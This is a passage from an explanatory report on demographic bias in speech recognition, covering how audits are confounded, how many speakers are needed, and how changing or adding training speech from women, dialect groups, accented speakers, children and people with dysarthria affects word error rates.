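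A simple comparison of the groups gave some odd results. Men had about twice the relative error of women, a much larger difference than most other studies have found. People aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than every other age group, although voices change little in middle age. Native English speakers did slightly worse than average, while speakers of several other first languages did better.

Before looking for the cause, Herron and colleagues checked two possible confounders. They removed recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio (how much louder the speech is than the background) below 10 decibels, where recognition often suffers. They also measured the proportion of words that were not in an English dictionary. This varied little between groups, and the groups with the highest WER were not consistently the ones that used the most non-standard words.

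The researchers then compared only speakers who were alike in every recorded trait except one. To measure the effect of gender, for example, they compared men and women of the same age group, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. The overall differences by age and gender disappeared. One likely reason for the original gender gap is that the men in Fair-Speech were far more likely than the women to be Black.

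The ethnic gap remained for all three recognisers that Herron and colleagues tested. Black speakers had a significantly higher relative error and white speakers a significantly lower one. Only the Black native speakers had a high WER, which explains the strange result for native speakers.

Fair-Speech thus supports the view that recognisers make more errors on Black Americans' speech for reasons other than tape recording or a badly matched sample. It doesn't show what those reasons are. Differences in wording or microphones could still contribute, because the speakers chose their own words and a signal-to-noise ratio doesn't capture every difference between microphones.

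Some of the cleaning is also debatable. Herron and colleagues removed speakers whose WER was more than three standard deviations from the mean, reasoning that a few unusual individuals could distort a small group's average. But those speakers may be the people the recogniser serves worst. Similarly, if poorer people more often use a recogniser in noisy homes, removing noisy recordings shows how it would perform under equal conditions but understates the errors poorer people encounter.

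Even a comparison within one collection can mix sources. In the phoneme study, both recognisers made significantly more errors on CORAAL speakers under 20 than on most older groups. But the teams that recorded the different parts of CORAAL used different age brackets, such as 0 to 19 in one place and 0 to 29 in another, so the apparent effect of age may partly reflect where the recordings came from.

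### Matching and statistical adjustment

When researchers cannot make new recordings, they can select comparable ones from those they have. Koenecke and colleagues did this with propensity scores. A snippet's propensity score is the estimated probability that it came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They paired snippets from the two groups that had almost the same score and dropped the rest, which roughly halved the number of snippets. Matching balances only the traits used to compute the score, which did not include recording quality.

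Mei and colleagues took their recordings from AphasiaBank, a public collection of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. They used 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 segments from 216 people without it. The segments averaged 27 words in 39 seconds for people with aphasia and 100 words in 71 seconds for the control group. The researchers matched segments by age, gender, ethnicity, education, background noise and number of words, leaving 1,224 in each group.

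Before matching, WER was 6 to 10 points higher for people with aphasia, depending on the service. The matched segments gave similar results. Mei and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They estimated that WER was 6.6 points higher for people with aphasia, and 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, although AphasiaBank does not record which dialect people speak.

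Background noise hardly mattered because there was so little of it in either group's recordings. Silence mattered much more, raising WER by about 0.23 points for each additional percentage point of a recording it took up. It also made hallucinations more likely in Whisper, the only service in which the researchers found any. Of the 56 hallucinations they confirmed, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia.

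Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so adjusting for silence removes some of the difficulty that aphasia causes, whereas adjusting for background noise makes the comparison fairer because the noise comes from the recording. The figure of 6.6 points therefore estimates the effect of aphasia apart from its effect on pauses. An auditor who wants to know how well the service works for people with aphasia should not adjust for silence.

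The same problem arises with AAE. Adjusting for dialect density could make a racial gap disappear, but only because dialect is one of the ways the gap arises. Adjustment also can't help when two factors always occur together. If all recordings of one group were on tape and all recordings of the other were digital, no regression could separate the effect of group from the effect of recording format.

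### How many speakers an audit needs

Errors in two clips from the same person are not independent, since both depend on that person's voice and accent. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend calculating each speaker's WER first and then averaging across speakers. The number of speakers n that each group needs is about

n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

where δ is the gap that the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers within a group. The two z values depend on how much risk of error the researchers accept. For the usual standards, 95% confidence in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Herron and colleagues suggest 15 points as a reasonable value for σ. The formula then gives:

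| Gap to detect | Speakers per group |
|---|---|
| 16 points | 14 |
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 141 |

More speech from each person improves the estimate of that person's WER but does not reduce the differences between people, so ten hours of recordings from four speakers is still a sample of four people.

By this standard, Koenecke and colleagues had enough speakers to detect the 16-point gap they found. They published standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3 points for the two groups' averages, about what one would expect from treating each group's 2,141 snippets as independent. Calculated from the 73 and 42 speakers instead, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.9 points. The 95% interval would run from roughly 10 to 22 points, which is much less precise but still clearly above zero.

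Scott and colleagues report highly significant differences between their ethnic groups, using a model that allowed for variation between speakers. By the formula, though, an audit with four speakers per group could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Speakers may vary less when they read a word list than when they talk freely, which would make a smaller gap detectable. But a 5-point gap between two groups of four is still weak evidence about the wider population. The collection they used has only five African Americans among its 112 speakers, so they could not have added many more to that group.

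### A procedure for a sound comparison

An audit that avoids most of these problems would go as follows.

1. Recruit both groups from the same region, and match them by age, gender, education and first language. For a 10-point gap, aim for at least 35 people per group.
2. Record everyone with the same microphone, at the same distance, in similar rooms. Check the signal-to-noise ratio for each group.
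3. Have everyone read the same passage and then talk freely about the same topics. The reading isolates pronunciation and voice, and the conversation adds grammar, vocabulary and style.
4. Give the same transcribers written rules for dialect grammar, fillers and repetitions. If two conventions are reasonable, score the output against both.
5. Cut the recordings into clips of similar length, and run them all through the same version of the recogniser with the same settings.
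6. Calculate a WER for each speaker and average these within each group. To measure uncertainty, draw speakers at random with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the gap.
7. Compare groups that should not differ, such as people aged 35 to 44 and 45 to 54. A large gap between them suggests that something other than age differs between the groups, and that the main comparison may have the same fault.

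## Experiments that change the mix of speakers in training

Researchers test how the speakers in the training set affect a recogniser's errors by training the same network several times, changing only the recordings, and running every version on the same test. An audit cannot show this effect because it compares recognisers as their developers built them.

Changing one group's share of the training data usually changes something else as well. If the total amount of speech stays fixed, more from one group means less from another. If the new speech is added to the existing data, the training set grows, which tends to lower word error rates for everyone. A set with more women also contains different individual women, some of whom may happen to sound more like the test speakers.

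### Women and men in LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech suits these experiments because it has about 1,100 women and 1,200 men. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) used it in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* to train an encoder-decoder recogniser from scratch, with a separate language model. They tested each version of the recogniser on 87 recordings by 40 other readers. A minus sign in the last column means men had the higher WER.

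| Women's share of recordings | Total recordings | WER, women | WER, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 3,816 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 3,816 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 3,816 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| 100% | 2,671 | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points |

The gap shrank as women's share rose, but it was still 1.9 points when the shares were equal. The gap was statistically significant at the researchers' strict 99% confidence level only in the sets with no women and with 30% women.

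The 30% set had as many recordings of men as the all-male set, plus 1,145 of women. Women's WER was 3.8 points lower with the 30% set than with the all-male set, and men's was 0.8 points lower. Similarly, the 70% set added 1,145 recordings of men to the number in the all-female set, and men's WER fell by 4.4 points and women's by 1.3. The first recordings of a missing group lowered that group's WER much more than further ones did. Women's WER was no lower with 1,908 recordings of women than with 1,145.

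Chance may explain much of the variation among the three middle rows. Men's WER was lower with the 70% set than with the 50% set, although the 70% set had fewer men. Garnerin and colleagues also drew two more sets at random with equal shares of women and men. Women's WER was 10.2% with one and 8.3% with the other, compared with 11.0% with the original 50% set. Women's WER therefore varied by up to 2.7 points among three sets with the same share of women, about twice the difference between the 30% and 70% sets. The researchers concluded that which individuals were in the training set mattered more than how many of them were women.

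ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, repeated the experiment with a recogniser that had already been trained on both men's and women's speech. They fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on eleven sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings each, with women's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They tested on recordings of 17 women and 16 men from LibriSpeech's harder test set.

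| Women's share | WER, women | WER, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 2.62 points |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 points |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 points |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 points |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 0.78 points |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 points |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 points |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 points |
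| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 points |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 points |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 points |

The gap was smallest when the fine-tuning set contained only men. Fine-tuning on this set still cut women's WER by 3.2 points, probably because Whisper adapted to the reading style of audiobooks or to LibriSpeech's transcription conventions. Whisper had also been trained on women's speech before the experiment, so "0% women" here means that fine-tuning added no women's speech, whereas in the 2021 experiment it meant that the model had been trained on none.

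Women's share of the training set hardly predicted their WER. Across the eleven sets, its correlation was 0.07 with women's WER and 0.36 with men's. The 70% set gave the lowest WER for both sexes, and the 80% set gave one of the highest for both. ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that 60% to 70% women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but a real effect of share would probably be smoother, and they ran each mix only once. They also suggest that sets made up mostly of men cover too few high-pitched voices, but women's WER with no women in the set was slightly below its average across the eleven.

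Training on equal shares of women and men did not produce equal error rates in either experiment. Women had higher error rates in the first, and men had slightly higher rates in the second, as they did with most other mixes. A gap near zero is not the best target either, since training on the set with 70% women gave a lower WER for both sexes than training on the set with none.

### The gender mix in pre-training

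A group's speech can also be missing from pre-training. *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022) compares two French wav2vec 2.0 encoders, one pre-trained on 1,041 hours of women's speech and the other on 1,006 hours of men's, with an existing encoder pre-trained on 1,096 hours of both. The researchers then trained recognisers on the same 68 hours of TED talks, half by women and half by men. They left the encoder unchanged in one kind of recogniser and fine-tuned the whole network in the other.

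| Pre-training speech | Encoder fixed: women | Encoder fixed: men | Fine-tuned: women | Fine-tuned: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 22.3% | 25.7% | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Men only | 23.4% | 25.4% | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| Both | 22.9% | 25.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |

When the encoder was kept fixed, the mix of women and men in pre-training changed WER by about a point for women and less for men. When the encoder was fine-tuned, pre-training on both sexes rather than one lowered WER by roughly 5 points for both groups. WER for women was lower with an encoder pre-trained on about 575 hours of women's speech and 520 hours of men's than with one pre-trained on 1,041 hours of women's speech. However, the researchers stopped training the single-sex encoders at 125,000 updates instead of 200,000 because training became unstable. They still judged the encoders comparable.

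Women had a lower WER than men in every row, even after pre-training on men alone. The test included only four women and six men, so the gap may reflect those ten speakers more than a general difference between women and men.

*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) describes an experiment on classifiers that identify individual speech sounds from an encoder's output. Some classifiers were trained on all speakers and others on a single group. In the later layers, the same groups had the best results whichever group a classifier was trained on. The order sometimes changed only in the first few layers, for age and dialect among others. This fits Herron and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning does little to remove differences already present after pre-training.

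### Three dialects of Irish

The clearest experiment on dialect balance concerns Irish, which has three main dialects (Ulster, Connacht and Munster) and no standard spoken form. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on 12 training sets. They began with equal amounts of each dialect, then removed one dialect at a time or added 30 hours of one. The test set had equal amounts of each dialect, with speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. They used no separate language model, so WERs were high.

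| Training set | Hours | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 37 | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| No Ulster | 38 | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| No Connacht | 37 | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| No Munster | 37 | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |
| Equal shares, larger set | 54 | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Larger set plus 30 hours of Ulster | 84 | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| Larger set plus 30 hours of Connacht | 84 | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
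| Larger set plus 30 hours of Munster | 84 | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

The first four sets are almost the same size, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing one dialect with others. Leaving out Ulster speech raised WER for Ulster speakers by 13 points, and leaving out Munster speech raised it for Munster speakers by 12. Leaving out Connacht speech raised WER for Connacht speakers by only 5 points, probably because their dialect lies between the other two, so training on both helps the model recognize it.

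When each dialect had an equal share of the training speech, Ulster speakers still had the highest WER, 5.6 points above Munster speakers. Even with 46 hours of Ulster speech and 16 of Munster, Ulster's WER was 5.2 points higher. This may be partly because Ulster speakers gained less from speech in the other dialects. An extra 30 hours of Connacht or Munster speech lowered their WER by under 3 points, while 30 hours of their own dialect lowered it by 6.4. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the "own examples" term is large for Ulster and small for Connacht. The added speech was mostly conversation from broadcasts, while the original training speech was read aloud, so 30 hours of matching speech might have lowered WER more.

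Lonergan and colleagues therefore plan to collect more Ulster speech than an equal split would require. They also expect extra Munster speech to help Connacht speakers more than extra Connacht speech would help Munster speakers.

### First languages and non-native accents

Some groups may stay harder to recognise even when the training set includes them. In 2022, Chan, Choe and colleagues tested Otter, a commercial transcription service, on 24 varieties of English, 21 of them non-native (*Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes*). WER was lower for the varieties that Otter claimed to support than for the others. But within both sets, Otter did worse on people whose first language was tonal, such as Mandarin, in which the pitch of a syllable can change which word it is.

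Chan and colleagues conclude that including more varieties in training may help, but that some of the bias comes from the structure of the speaker's first language. Their study is an audit, because Otter, not the researchers, chose the training speech. We can't tell from Otter's claim to support a variety how many hours of it were in the training data. Even among the varieties it supported, Otter may have had less speech from people with tonal first languages.

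In *Some voices are too common*, Maison and Estève (2023) fine-tuned a French wav2vec 2.0 encoder on different selections from Common Voice, each containing 50,000 recordings (about 71 hours). They tested it on 26 hours of recordings, also from Common Voice.

| Training set | Speakers | WER, accent of France | WER, other accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent of France only | 432 | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| Half and half | 432 | 13.4% | 18.0% |
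| Other accents only | 432 | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| Equal shares by gender, age and accent | 1,079 | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Random sample | about 5,300 | 12.6% | 17.4% |

The researchers stress that the accented-only set did no better on accented speech than the random sample, which contained little of it. However, the random sample had 12 times as many speakers. Among the three sets with 432 speakers, replacing French accents with others lowered WER on other accents by 1.9 points and raised it on French ones by 1.2, as expected, so the gap fell from 6.7 points to 3.6. That may understate the effect, because the researchers had to repeat some recordings to fill the accented-only set.

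Their results for gender, with 598 speakers in each set, resemble those from LibriSpeech. Women's WER was 16.9% after fine-tuning on women only, 17.0% on an even mix and 17.7% on men only. Men's WER was lower than women's in all three cases. Maison and Estève blame the encoder's pre-training speech, which included almost no accented French and, where the speaker's gender was known, much more speech from men than from women.

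*Accented Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that adding about 45 hours of accented English to the fine-tuning data, without replacing other speech, cut WER on accented speech from 28.8% to 20.4% and did not change WER on short spoken queries. Some of that gain may have occurred because the training and test recordings came from matching sources.

Training on more speech from every group may not narrow the relative differences in WER between groups. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) describes fine-tuning on 248 hours of Casual Conversations, a dataset labelled by age, gender and skin tone. WER fell a lot, but the relative differences did not shrink. The researchers suspected that this was due to differences in speaking style that the labels did not record.

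In a newer test, though, fine-tuning sharply narrowed the gap between accents. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports results for Whisper on the Edinburgh collection of conversations between people with more than 40 accents of English. Ordinary fine-tuning on this collection cut the large model's average WER across accents from 58.3% to 26.7%, and the gap between the best and worst accents from 114 points to 30. A 114-point gap requires a WER above 100% for at least one accent, so part of the improvement probably came from fewer inserted words. Three training methods meant to even out error rates across accents all gave a worse average than ordinary fine-tuning. A combined method lowered the average to 24.1% but left the gap at 30.8 points.

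### African American English and pre-trained encoders

Koenecke and colleagues' explanation for the racial gap is that training data includes too little speech from Black Americans. Testing this directly would require an experiment that varies the amount of that speech. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) partly tested it in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* by changing the pre-training while keeping the transcribed training speech the same.

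They froze four pre-trained encoders and trained a small recogniser on top of each with 100 hours of LibriSpeech, in which AAE grammar is rare. They trained a fifth recogniser with no pre-trained encoder. The AAE test speech came from CORAAL. The mainstream speech came from the Nationwide Speech Project, a collection of recordings of young white Americans from six dialect regions. After they matched the two sets by age, gender and clip length, 922 clips remained from each.

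| Encoder | Pre-training speech | WER, AAE | WER, mainstream | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 74.8% | 65.3% | 1.15 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | English audiobooks | 52.8% | 37.2% | 1.42 |
| XLS-R | many languages, mostly European Parliament | 52.7% | 39.0% | 1.35 |
| HuBERT | English audiobooks, larger set | 43.7% | 29.8% | 1.47 |
| WavLM | podcasts, YouTube, audiobooks, European Parliament | 28.1% | 21.3% | 1.32 |

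Pre-training cut WER by an average of 51% for mainstream speakers and 41% for AAE speakers. Of the four encoders, WavLM had the most varied English pre-training speech, the lowest WERs and the smallest gap between the groups, at 6.8 points. This is consistent with broader sources helping AAE speakers, but the encoders also differ in their training methods, and no one has measured how much AAE is in WavLM's YouTube and podcast recordings.

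Some of the gap may come from differences in recording quality. The mainstream speakers sat in a sound-attenuated booth, while the AAE interviews include the Princeville tapes. On an automatic 1-to-5 measure of audio quality, the mainstream clips averaged 3.00 and the AAE clips 2.29. Within CORAAL, WER rose with dialect density for all five recognisers, which suggests that dialect also contributes, though the Princeville tapes again make the effects of dialect and recording quality hard to separate.

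Chang and colleagues also cite an experiment that did change the share of AAE, in which a recogniser trained only on AAE did 18.6% better than one trained on both AAE and mainstream English. This suggests that adding mainstream speech to the training data can make a recogniser worse when it has to serve one dialect, as one would expect from the "pin" and "pen" example.

### More speakers or more hours

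Since two sets with the same share of each group can give such different results, the number of individual speakers may matter as much as the groups they belong to. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) varied the number of speakers and the number of hours separately in LibriSpeech. One of their methods was self-training, in which a recogniser transcribes new speech and is then trained on its own transcripts. With 10 hours of transcribed speech and about 108 hours of untranscribed speech, WER fell from 28.3% to 23.2% when the transcribed part came from 120 people instead of 24, but only to 23.0% when it came from 251.

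For wav2vec 2.0, the same increase from 24 to 251 speakers lowered WER only from 47.4% to 43.9%. Adding hours of untranscribed speech had a much larger effect. With 10 transcribed hours, the large version's WER fell from 49% to 23% when the pre-training data grew from about 100 hours to 400. Berrebbi and colleagues found that more speakers lowered WER on average, but they did not compare groups of speakers, so they could not tell whether those with the highest WER benefited.

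Maison and Estève made that comparison by training on 50,000 recordings again, this time from all 6,756 speakers in the French training data. The WER was 13.4%, against 13.7% for the random sample. With 9,500 speakers, it was 13.3%. Both sets lowered WER for every gender, age and accent group, and the researchers advise developers to maximise the number of speakers before they consider balance. The gains are small, though, and adding speakers also adds new rooms and microphones.

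The 2025 successor to this work, *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, separates the effect of accent diversity from that of the number of speakers. For English, the researchers trained models on one hour of reading from each of 20 Americans, then replaced up to four of them with one Irish, one British, one Canadian and one New Zealand speaker. They tested on non-native speakers with six first languages, including Hindi, Korean and Arabic. The replacements made little difference. By contrast, spreading five hours of American speech over 15 people instead of 5 lowered the share of wrong characters from 17.3% to 15.7%.

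These results are consistent with the Irish ones, because the researchers did not test any of the accents they added, and each added accent came from a single person. Adding New Zealand English did not help with Korean accents, whereas adding Ulster Irish helped a great deal with Ulster Irish. When a developer knows which group the recogniser fails, recordings of that group are the better choice, but more speakers of any kind are a reasonable substitute when the future users are unknown.

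### How far chance moves the gap

Two training runs on the same recordings produce slightly different networks if they use different random seeds. A random seed is a number that sets, among other things, the order in which the software processes the recordings. Most of the experiments on speaker groups report results from one run for each training set.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a recogniser with an LLM decoder, on 460 hours of LibriSpeech with six different seeds, starting each run from the same network. They tested the resulting models on Common Voice and on Fair-Speech, the collection of voice commands that Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*.

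On held-out clean LibriSpeech recordings, the six runs had WERs within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. Testing only on recordings like those in the training set would not have revealed this problem. For Black speakers in Fair-Speech, whose WER was the highest of any ethnic group, the runs differed by up to 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

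The researchers also varied the number of audio tokens the LLM receives per second of speech, over a nearly threefold range. This number explained 8.3% of the variation in the ethnic gap, while the random seed explained 85.3%. It explained 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

They then worked out how much two single runs must differ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the threshold for 95% confidence is

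1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

| Measure | σ between seeds | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups, gap divided by overall WER | 0.108 | 0.30 |
| Ethnic groups, WER ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 |
| Women and men, WER ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 |
| Accents in Common Voice, WER ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 |

If one recogniser has a WER ratio of 2.0 between ethnic groups and another has 2.6, a different random seed could explain the difference. Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs give only a rough estimate of σ. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered less on most measures, but the first threshold fell only from 0.30 to 0.28.

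The thresholds do not apply exactly to other recognisers, but they roughly indicate which earlier differences to trust. The WER ratios of the four encoders in the AAE experiment run from 1.32 to 1.47, much too close to rank them. For the Whisper experiment on gender, a better guide is the harder LibriSpeech test, where σ was 4.7% of WER. At a WER of 9%, that makes the threshold about 1.2 points. The women's WERs of 8.0% with 20% women in training and 8.5% with 50% are therefore indistinguishable, and the gaps under half a point cannot be ranked. The jump between 70% and 80% women exceeds the threshold, but it may still be chance, because it is the largest of ten steps and Whisper may vary more between runs than Granite.

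Leaving a group out altogether has much bigger effects. Irish speakers from Ulster and Munster lost 12 to 13 points. In the 2021 LibriSpeech experiment, women's WER when training included no women was 3.7 points above the highest of the three results with equal shares of women and men.

Some gaps also hold steady from run to run. In *AfriBED*, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys (2026) fine-tuned four recognisers for each of two Zambian languages, Bemba and Nyanja, with three runs of each. Every group of speakers read the same sentences, and every recogniser did better on native speakers. One Bemba recogniser's character error rate was 3.17 percentage points higher for non-native speakers, and this gap had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points between runs. Its gap between women and men was 0.41 points, with a standard deviation of 0.18. For one Nyanja recogniser, the gap between native and non-native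 speakers was 18.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.

Ginjala and colleagues kept the recordings fixed, so their thresholds account for variation between seeds but not for the random selection of speakers, which affected WER more than the seed did in the 2021 experiment. An experiment that allowed for both might draw five random sets of speakers at each of five shares and train on each set with three seeds, for a total of 75 training runs.

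## Adding recordings of the missing speakers

Changing the mix of speakers in a collection can't help people it leaves out, such as three-year-olds or people with a speech disorder. Developers have to record those people, or find and transcribe existing recordings. They often switch to a newer recogniser at the same time, and that might make fewer errors even without the added speech.

### Children

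Young children drop, swap and replace sounds as they learn to talk, so "banana" becomes "nana", "elephant" becomes "ephelant" and "cup" becomes "tup". DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that in June 2025, Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on a small amount of child speech, had WERs of 40% to 76% on speech from children under six. Leading recognisers had WERs of 6% to 7% on adult benchmarks, but those recordings came from other sources, so age may not explain the whole difference.

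DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, set out to narrow this gap with money from the Gates Foundation. It gathered existing collections of English child speech, and its transcribers annotated 253 hours. From January to April 2026, more than 800 people competed to build the best recognisers of children's speech. DrivenData then fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser with an LLM decoder, on 372 hours from more than 3,600 children, and released the model as pasketti-word. Its WER on held-out recordings was 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at ages 5 to 7 and 10% at ages 8 to 11.

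DrivenData describes this as roughly half the errors of leading open alternatives. But its charts compare pasketti-word with a medium-sized Whisper and with KidWhisper, not with Qwen3-ASR before fine-tuning, so the halving combines the effects of adding child speech and using a newer recogniser.

The competition provides some evidence about each. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, reproduce the test results of Kotaro Watanabe, who won the contest for transcribing words. Watanabe began with Parakeet, a transducer from NVIDIA, then changed to Qwen3-ASR. The table adds one result from Watanabe's own account in a forum discussion, *Now that we are done, who wants to talk about what worked?*

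| Recogniser | Child speech used in fine-tuning | WER, public test | WER, noisy classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | none | 32.0% | 56.8% |
| Parakeet | yes | 23.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR | strictly filtered | 22.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | loosely filtered | 19.8% | 49.7% |

The strict filter kept a clip only if Parakeet's output had a WER below 15% against the human transcript. Watanabe wanted to exclude wrong transcripts, which could teach the recogniser to hallucinate. But results kept improving as the filter loosened, and the version that did best on Watanabe's own validation data accepted clips with a WER of up to 90%. So many of the clips that the strict filter removed were useful.

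Fine-tuning on child speech lowered Parakeet's overall word error rate by 8.5 points. Switching to Qwen3-ASR with the strict filter lowered it by only one more point, which suggests that most of the overall gain came from the recordings. But in noisy classrooms, fine-tuning hardly helped Parakeet. Watanabe gives no result for Qwen3-ASR without fine-tuning, so how much that model contributed to the final improvement remains uncertain.

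Li (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, using 288 hours of speech from the same competition. Li left Parakeet's parameters unchanged and trained adapters, which are small networks added between its layers, with about 1% as many parameters as Parakeet. None of the children in the test set were in the training set.

| Age | Hours added | Children in training | WER before | WER after |
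|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 27 | 200 | 58.2% | about 37% |
| 5–7 | 72 | 1,629 | 34.2% | 14.9% |
| 8–11 | 180 | 1,012 | 14.7% | about 8.5% |
| 12 and over | 6 | 148 | 41.1% | 4.8% |
| All, including unknown ages | 288 | 2,993 | 23.8% | 12.5% |

WER almost halved overall with the same base recogniser. It fell most in the oldest group, which had only six hours of training speech. Those recordings consist of single words from pronunciation tasks, so Parakeet probably adapted to the task as much as to teenagers' speech. Li warns that age is confounded with the type of task and recording in this collection. The result for the youngest group is also imprecise, because the test included only 13 children aged 3 or 4.

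Giving each age group its own adapter on top of the shared one lowered overall WER only from 12.5% to 12.3%. Most of the gain came from training on child speech of any kind.

### Child speech from somewhere else

Fine-tuning on recordings of children helps much less when the test recordings come from a different source. In *CHILDES-Aligned*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) prepared 283 hours of speech from CHILDES, an archive of natural conversations between children and adults. They fine-tuned three recognisers on this speech and tested them on four other collections. RSR has children repeating set sentences, MyST has conversations with a science tutor, OGI Kids has mostly read sentences, single words and digits, and CMU Kids has sentences read aloud.

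| Recogniser | RSR | MyST | OGI Kids | CMU Kids | Average relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 25.2% → 21.4% | 12.8% → 11.5% | 69.3% → 24.2% | 16.3% → 18.3% | 19.5% |
| Parakeet | 24.7% → 22.5% | 10.5% → 10.7% | 18.3% → 17.1% | 15.2% → 15.1% | 3.6% |
| Canary | 28.9% → 26.4% | 9.5% → 9.7% | 18.6% → 15.8% | 15.8% → 15.7% | 5.6% |

Whisper's large average gain depends on OGI Kids, where it started far behind the other two models. On the remaining three collections, it reduced errors by an average of only about 4%, similar to the other models' reductions. Three of the twelve results got worse.

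By contrast, *KIRA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a version of Parakeet on MyST itself lowered its WER on MyST by 40%, from 14.91% to 8.95%. A larger amount of other child speech brought no improvement on MyST. Part of the benefit of training on speech from the same collection must come from learning its topics, microphones and transcription style. Zheng, Hu and colleagues also note that their cleaning favours speech that is easy to recognise.

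Reported improvements also depend on the baseline. *KIRA* reports a WER of 38.12% for an untuned large Whisper on MyST, about three times the 12.8% in *CHILDES-Aligned*. The two teams may have used different versions of Whisper or prepared the recordings differently. A claim to have halved Whisper's errors therefore means little without the details of the test.

In *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, the contestant ZFTurbo reports a word error rate that roughly doubled, from 10.05% on recordings held back from the competition's training data to 20.37% on the hidden test.

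### Speech disorders

Dysarthria, or impaired control of the speech muscles, can result from Parkinson's disease, a stroke or cerebral palsy. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that until 2023, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for standard tests had 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest published error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria but only by a factor of three for people with it, so the ratio of the second group's error rate to the first's grew by about two thirds.

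The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois with five technology companies, was set up to supply the missing recordings. For a 2025 competition, its organisers offered speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or the effects of a stroke. The recordings totalled about 415 hours, of which 290 were for training.

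The organisers' baseline, Whisper large-v2 without fine-tuning, had a WER of 17.82% on the final test. The winning team reached 8.11% with a fine-tuned Parakeet model, but the organisers give no result for Parakeet before fine-tuning. The third-placed team fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 and reached 10.51%, which is 41% below the baseline. The recordings don't account for all of that reduction, because the team also added steps to remove hallucinations.

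The scoring was lenient for every system. It capped each utterance's WER at 100% and used the lower of two WERs, one measured against a human transcript that included false starts and repetitions and the other against a human transcript that omitted them.

People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech because the project had at first recruited only them. Yet recognition improved more for people with ALS. The baseline had a WER of about 17% for both groups, while the five best systems averaged 10.06% for Parkinson's and 7.36% for ALS. The organisers suggest that the ALS speakers in the test varied less. The test included 50 people across all five conditions, so a few individuals could also have caused the difference.

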